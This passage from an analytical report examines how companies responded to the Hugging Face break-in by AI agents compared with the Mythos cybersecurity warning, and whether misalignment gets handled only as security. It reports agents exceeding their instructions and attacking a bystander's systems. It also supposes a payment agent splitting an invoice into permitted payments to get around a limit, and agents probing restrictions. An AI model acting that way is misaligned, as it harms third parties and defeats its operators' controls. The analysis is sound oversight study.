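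Four of Tredger's six witnesses work for security companies, a fifth works for the data company Cloudera, and the sixth runs an AI advisory business. Security companies do best if customers stay worried but keep using agents that need protection, so "Nobody is cancelling" suits the witnesses' interests. The claim may still be true, since Collard speaks to many companies and her account of the questions is detailed. Her account is also a little unflattering to the industry, because few vendors could answer the last question convincingly.

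Her sample is also likely to miss the companies that matter most here. A company that dropped its agents in August would have little reason to discuss them with a security adviser in September. Directors also tend to ask a security adviser about security, and would probably ask the chief executive whether to use agents at all.

### What companies altered after July

Surveys from before and after the break-in give mixed evidence of its effect. In VentureBeat's small samples, the share of respondents who expected to keep human review of changes to live systems doubled from July to August. In Gartner's quarterly survey of risk managers, agentic AI fell out of the top five emerging risks in the same quarter as the break-in. IBM's September survey of executives asked about incidents over a whole year, so the effect of this one can't be isolated. The VentureBeat result is the best sign of a change,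 but it is based on what 140 volunteers said they expected to do.

No company that only uses AI appears to have said publicly that it paused, restricted or replaced an agent because of Hugging Face. Some probably did so quietly. But four banks discussed Mythos on earnings calls within nine days of its launch, and a month later Reuters found people who described the repairs. If many large companies had taken such steps with their agents after July, similar reports would probably have come out by December.

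OpenAI, a developer, made the clearest public changes. It paused training of its most advanced models in September after its agents again exceeded their instructions, and then withheld a new model because of its behaviour. The White House Accord that followed also put its obligations on developers, so a company using their models could reasonably conclude that someone else was dealing with the problem.

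### Why the Mythos warning travelled further

The two warnings differed in almost everything that helps a warning move through a company.

| | Mythos | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the company itself | Flaws in the bank's own software, which tests could list | Someone else's agents attacked someone else's systems |
| Official backing | Finance officials addressed bank chief executives directly | Officials mostly addressed AI developers |
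| Budget and owner | Security budget, under the CISO | Divided among the manager who wanted the agent, the IT department and the CISO |
| Clear action | Fix the flaws, most serious first | Limit, watch or withdraw agents, depending on what they do |
| Deadline | 31 October for large eurozone banks; similar models expected within months | None |

Because all five differences favour Mythos, the two cases alone cannot show which mattered most. Banks and utilities are a better comparison because both heard about the same model as a cybersecurity threat. The Treasury summoned banks, and the ECB later set them a deadline. American utilities were encouraged to hold a conversation, and in July they got a White House clearing house called Gold Eagle. Their association also runs a voluntary programme to assess members' security, and S&P Global reports that the association extended the application period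 by a month so more members could take part. There is no account of utilities repairing flaws in days instead of weeks.

Official pressure is one plausible reason for the difference. Utilities also had less access to the model, and a security executive told Axios that the devices running ships and phone masts are harder to update than ordinary software. Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that a bank reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The comparison suggests that calling something a cybersecurity problem isn't enough to get it fixed, and that it helps a great deal if a regulator wants to see the plan.

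### Does misalignment have to become cybersecurity first?

The Mythos case shows only that companies can act quickly on a severe AI warning when it is presented as a security problem. It does not prove the popular explanation that misalignment changes companies' decisions only after someone has redescribed it as cybersecurity. Mythos was a warning about attackers with a powerful tool, so nobody had to redescribe it.

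The Hugging Face case is the real test of the explanation, and gives it some support. Two of the board questions Collard reported, about what an agent can reach and who is watching it, are questions a CISO would ask about any user account. The penetration tests and new products fit the same pattern. Some witnesses did use the other vocabulary. Ian van Rensburg of Check Point told Tredger that what was new was "the misalignment between what agents did and what their operators ...". But Check Point sells security software, and the measures customers can buy from such companies deal with access.

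The word "only" is too strong for two reasons. First, OpenAI held back its new model because of how the model itself behaved. Second, Collard's question about whether the vendor can prove containment is more about the vendor's models than the customer's security, since a proper answer would require evidence of how those models behave when pursuing something outside their limits. Still, among companies that buy AI, the visible responses to misalignment have so far been security measures, and nobody has publicly described a different kind.

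### The case for treating it as security

For a company that only uses AI, this may well be the right response. The manufacturer with the payment agent can restrict what the agent has access to, which helps whatever the cause of a failure, even though it cannot retrain the model or determine its underlying goals. The CISO already has staff, a budget and the authority to suspend an account, while a new "misalignment team" would first have to obtain them. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros told Alspach that the answer was "almost too simple, which is good security practice", with some new controls for agents.

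Ford makes the security view more demanding than it sounds, because he counts a restriction only if it holds "while an agent is actively probing it". A company that tested its restrictions this way would learn something about misalignment, even if it never used the term. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, since stronger isolation would have prevented the damage whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

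This approach is weak against an agent that misbehaves while using only the access it was given. Suppose the manufacturer's directors read about Hugging Face and put Collard's three questions to the CISO. They learn that the agent can reach only the payment system, that the security team gets an alert if it logs in from somewhere unusual, and that the vendor has a certificate and a good written answer about containment. The directors would be right to find this reassuring, but none of it would have stopped the agent from splitting a €46,000 invoice into five payments, each of which it had permission to make.

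Security teams also tend to review agents one account at a time, so they can miss that agents in several departments run on the same model and share its tendency to work around limits.

The company may also overlook harm to others. Hugging Face was a bystander attacked by another organisation's agents, and that organisation's own systems were not the ones mainly harmed. A security budget exists to protect the company that pays for it. The manufacturer's CISO would probably notice an agent that leaked the company's price list sooner than one that kept querying a supplier's systems for information, particularly if the second agent was getting good results.

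The CISO can make an agent safer to run but seldom decides whether the company should run it. That decision stays with the executive who wanted the agent, and a successful security review makes it easier to say yes. A board that wants to know whether the company should be running its agents could add two questions to Collard's list. It could ask whether any agent has done something that its permissions allowed but its manager would have forbidden, and where else the company uses the same model. Someone would have to read the logs to answer the first question, and the CISO can answer the second from an inventory, if the company has one.
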